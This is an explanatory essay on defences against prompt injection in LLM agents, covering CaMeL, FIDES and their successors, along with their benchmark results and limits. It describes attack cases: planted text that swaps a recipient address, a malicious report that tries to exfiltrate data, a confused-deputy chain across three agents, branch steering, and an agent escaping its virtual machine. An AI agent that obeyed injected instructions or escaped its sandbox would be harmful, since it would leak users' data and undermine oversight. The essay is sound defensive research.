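### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as "email summary 1", without seeing what they contain.

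Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can get it to return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though the malicious text never reaches it.

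Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by tracking the address back to the notes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address.
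2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the email with tags that record its source and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter records that this address was derived from the email, so it is no more trustworthy than the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy for the sending tool. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user.

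*CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions. Each function receives a proposed action, the data that action would use and the tags on that data, and returns "allow" or "deny".

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are tags on data. Unlike Hardy's, they don't let a program that holds them do anything. Computer scientists usually call this approach information-flow control. CaMeL's plan is closer to Hardy's idea, because it fixes which tools the agent may use before any model has read a stranger's text.

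### FIDES: planning one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each item one label for trust and another for the people who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both:

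{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

FIDES enforces two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. The agent may send data only to people whom the data's label allows to read it. Developers can apply either rule or both to each tool.

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results from its planner in named variables. The planner can open a variable if it needs to, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so the rules block most consequential actions.

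One compromise for simple decisions is to let the planner ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker may control the answer, but a single bit is too small to carry new instructions, so a policy can let the planner act on the answer.

### Reading a document and emailing a summary

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a supplier's report and email a summary to Dana, a colleague. The report contains a prompt injection. The damage it can do depends on how the user set up the agent.

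| Arrangement | Authority the agent holds | What the malicious report could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own account, without a sandbox | All the user's files and mail, any keys on the disk, and the whole network | Send any of this to anyone, change or delete files, and steal keys for later use |
| A sandbox with the mail key behind a proxy | The files the user shared, and everything the key allows at the mail service | Send the shared files to anyone, and perhaps old messages too, but not steal the key |
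| CaMeL or FIDES with suitable policies | Reading this report and sending one message to Dana | Make the summary false, empty or misleading |

In the last arrangement, the planner takes Dana's name from the request. A quarantined model writes the summary, and the system places it in the body of the message. The report can't add a recipient or attach another file, because the only model that reads it can't control the recipients or attachments.

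The summary is still open to attack. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the text of a message to be trusted as well. That policy would prevent the agent from sending a summary of any outside document, which was its task. Dana and any agent that reads her mail have to treat the summary with care.

The design would give less protection if the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the contact named in the report, because the address would then come from an untrusted document. The system would have to refuse or ask the user, who might approve the attacker's address.

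### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent and never against FIDES with its policies switched on.

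The cost was in ordinary tasks with no attack present.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Completed by the undefended agent | Completed by FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| All (weighted) | 97 | 82% | 52% |

Some of this loss is by design. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. If the instructions include a payment, FIDES blocks the payment because it can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one. Other failures came from the model's mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

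The count of zero successful attacks also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company setting up a real agent would not have a list of attacks to label from. The benchmark also scored three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection. They excluded attacks for reasons such as the policy permitting the action or the attacker having changed only the wording of a text.

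Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type reduce task completion by up to 30 percent on the same benchmark.

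A newer test, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tried five models. One of CaMeL's designers took part. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1, where the success rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it fell from 24.6 to 0.4 percent. Without CaMeL, only 1.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

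On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so it may shrink as models improve.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that the best models no longer need such a design, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and a real attacker would adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which attacks on defences that rely on the model itself went from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than 90 percent of the time once attackers adapted. In the paper's own preliminary experiment, attacks on a defence outside the model succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. The researchers had not yet run that experiment on CaMeL.

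*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested new attacks. They succeeded 17.5 percent of the time without a defence and 2.5 percent with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5 percent of the tasks. A less secure defence let 7.5 percent of attacks through and completed 90 percent of the tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been as few as 40 cases. With that few, one more successful attack would raise the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Still, many companies would probably choose the less secure defence.

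CaMeL also uses more computing power. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent. CapLite, a simpler design, used 17,100 tokens, stopped every attack and was about as useful as CaMeL, so most of CaMeL's extra computation seems avoidable.

### Fewer questions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that comparing these designs with an undefended agent is unfair. The undefended agent in the benchmark acts without asking, but many real agents ask permission before doing anything consequential. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break a policy.

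With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3 percent of tasks without needing any approval, and FIDES finished 50.1 percent. A successor called PRUDENTIA, which gives the planner the policies so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1 percent.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of asking them to approve each action that follows from it. If a trustworthy email gives the agent ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But that answer matters more, because vouching for the email also means vouching for any instruction hidden in it.

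The argument works best for companies that require approval. Programmers who have turned the prompts off would compare FIDES with an agent that never asks, and they would notice the tasks it leaves unfinished. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that users will refuse requests caused by an attack. Fewer requests might make people more careful with each one, but the experiments did not involve real users.

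### Who writes the policies?

Somebody has to decide which tools are consequential, which data is trusted and who may read it. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must write and update these policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't simply add more AI, but he is nervous about anything that requires users to think about security policies. After twenty years working on application security, he still finds Amazon's permission system hard to understand.

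General rules reduce the work. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three generic policies, and used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it. That inference can be wrong, since someone may have forwarded the email. People also tend to add exceptions to general rules, as happened with Tymshare's rule for opening files.

A model could write the rules for each task. *CapLite* compares three defences in which a model produces some of its own security material. These defences completed about 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite did, but they let through 214 to 676 attacks. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935. The trade may be sensible for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but a few hundred successful attacks are too many for one that can make payments.

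Rules that work for one agent can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. One agent read a database that contained a malicious instruction. That agent and the lead agent both kept to their plans, but the lead agent included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data to an outsider.

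This third agent was a confused deputy, even though each agent had followed its own rules. The fix gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and made the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With that change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but completion of the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Work that can't be planned in advance

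A planner can plan a summary for Dana without reading anything, but it can't plan the repair of a program when nobody knows what is wrong with it. Most of a coding agent's decisions depend on text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early. An undefended agent could add a step when a result was unexpected, but CaMeL could follow only the paths already in its program. Sometimes a helper agent returned data for the wrong dates, and CaMeL carried on because its program didn't include a check for that.

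One answer is to write much longer plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer. Its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. At each branch, the plan's next step depends on what the agent finds. A malicious web page can't add a branch, but it may be able to influence which path the agent takes.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a successor that addresses this problem. It completed 36 of 86 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts at each, compared with 22 for the earlier version. Despite this improvement, it still failed more than half the tasks.

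FIDES suits coding somewhat better, because its planner can read a result and carry on. But after reading one untrusted file, the planner is no longer allowed to take consequential actions. If running a command counts as consequential, the agent can then do almost nothing.

A more workable arrangement would let the agent run commands freely inside a sandbox and apply the labels only to actions that reach outside it, such as publishing a package, sending a message or using a key. Nobody would have to list in advance what the agent will need, and the policies would cover a few actions instead of thousands. The user would still have to decide whether to run the finished program, which would be labeled untrusted, like everything else the agent had made.

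### Flaws beneath the policies

The interpreter that enforces the rules can also have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism by Garby, Gordon and Sands that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. If untrusted data determines which value a program assigns, that value may still be labeled trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility makes strong guarantees difficult, and proposes a simpler language built for security.

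Lampson's covert channels also remain a problem. FIDES controls where data goes, but someone who observes the agent's actions may learn something from their order or timing. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this. Preventing it would require forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

The tools and the operating system sit below the interpreter. Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES all assume the tools are trustworthy. But the tool that opens the supplier's report has to parse an untrusted file. If the tool has a memory error, an attacker can take control of it without manipulating any model, and labels on the data won't prevent it. Browser makers put their parsers in a sandbox for this reason.

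Some of these designs make kernel flaws harder for an attacker to reach than others. An assistant that can only read mail and send messages gives an attacker no direct way to run code, so most kernel flaws are out of reach unless the attacker first compromises one of its tools. A coding agent has to run programs, any of which may attack the kernel. Trail of Bits' agent escaped its virtual machine, and a policy on what it could email would not have prevented that.
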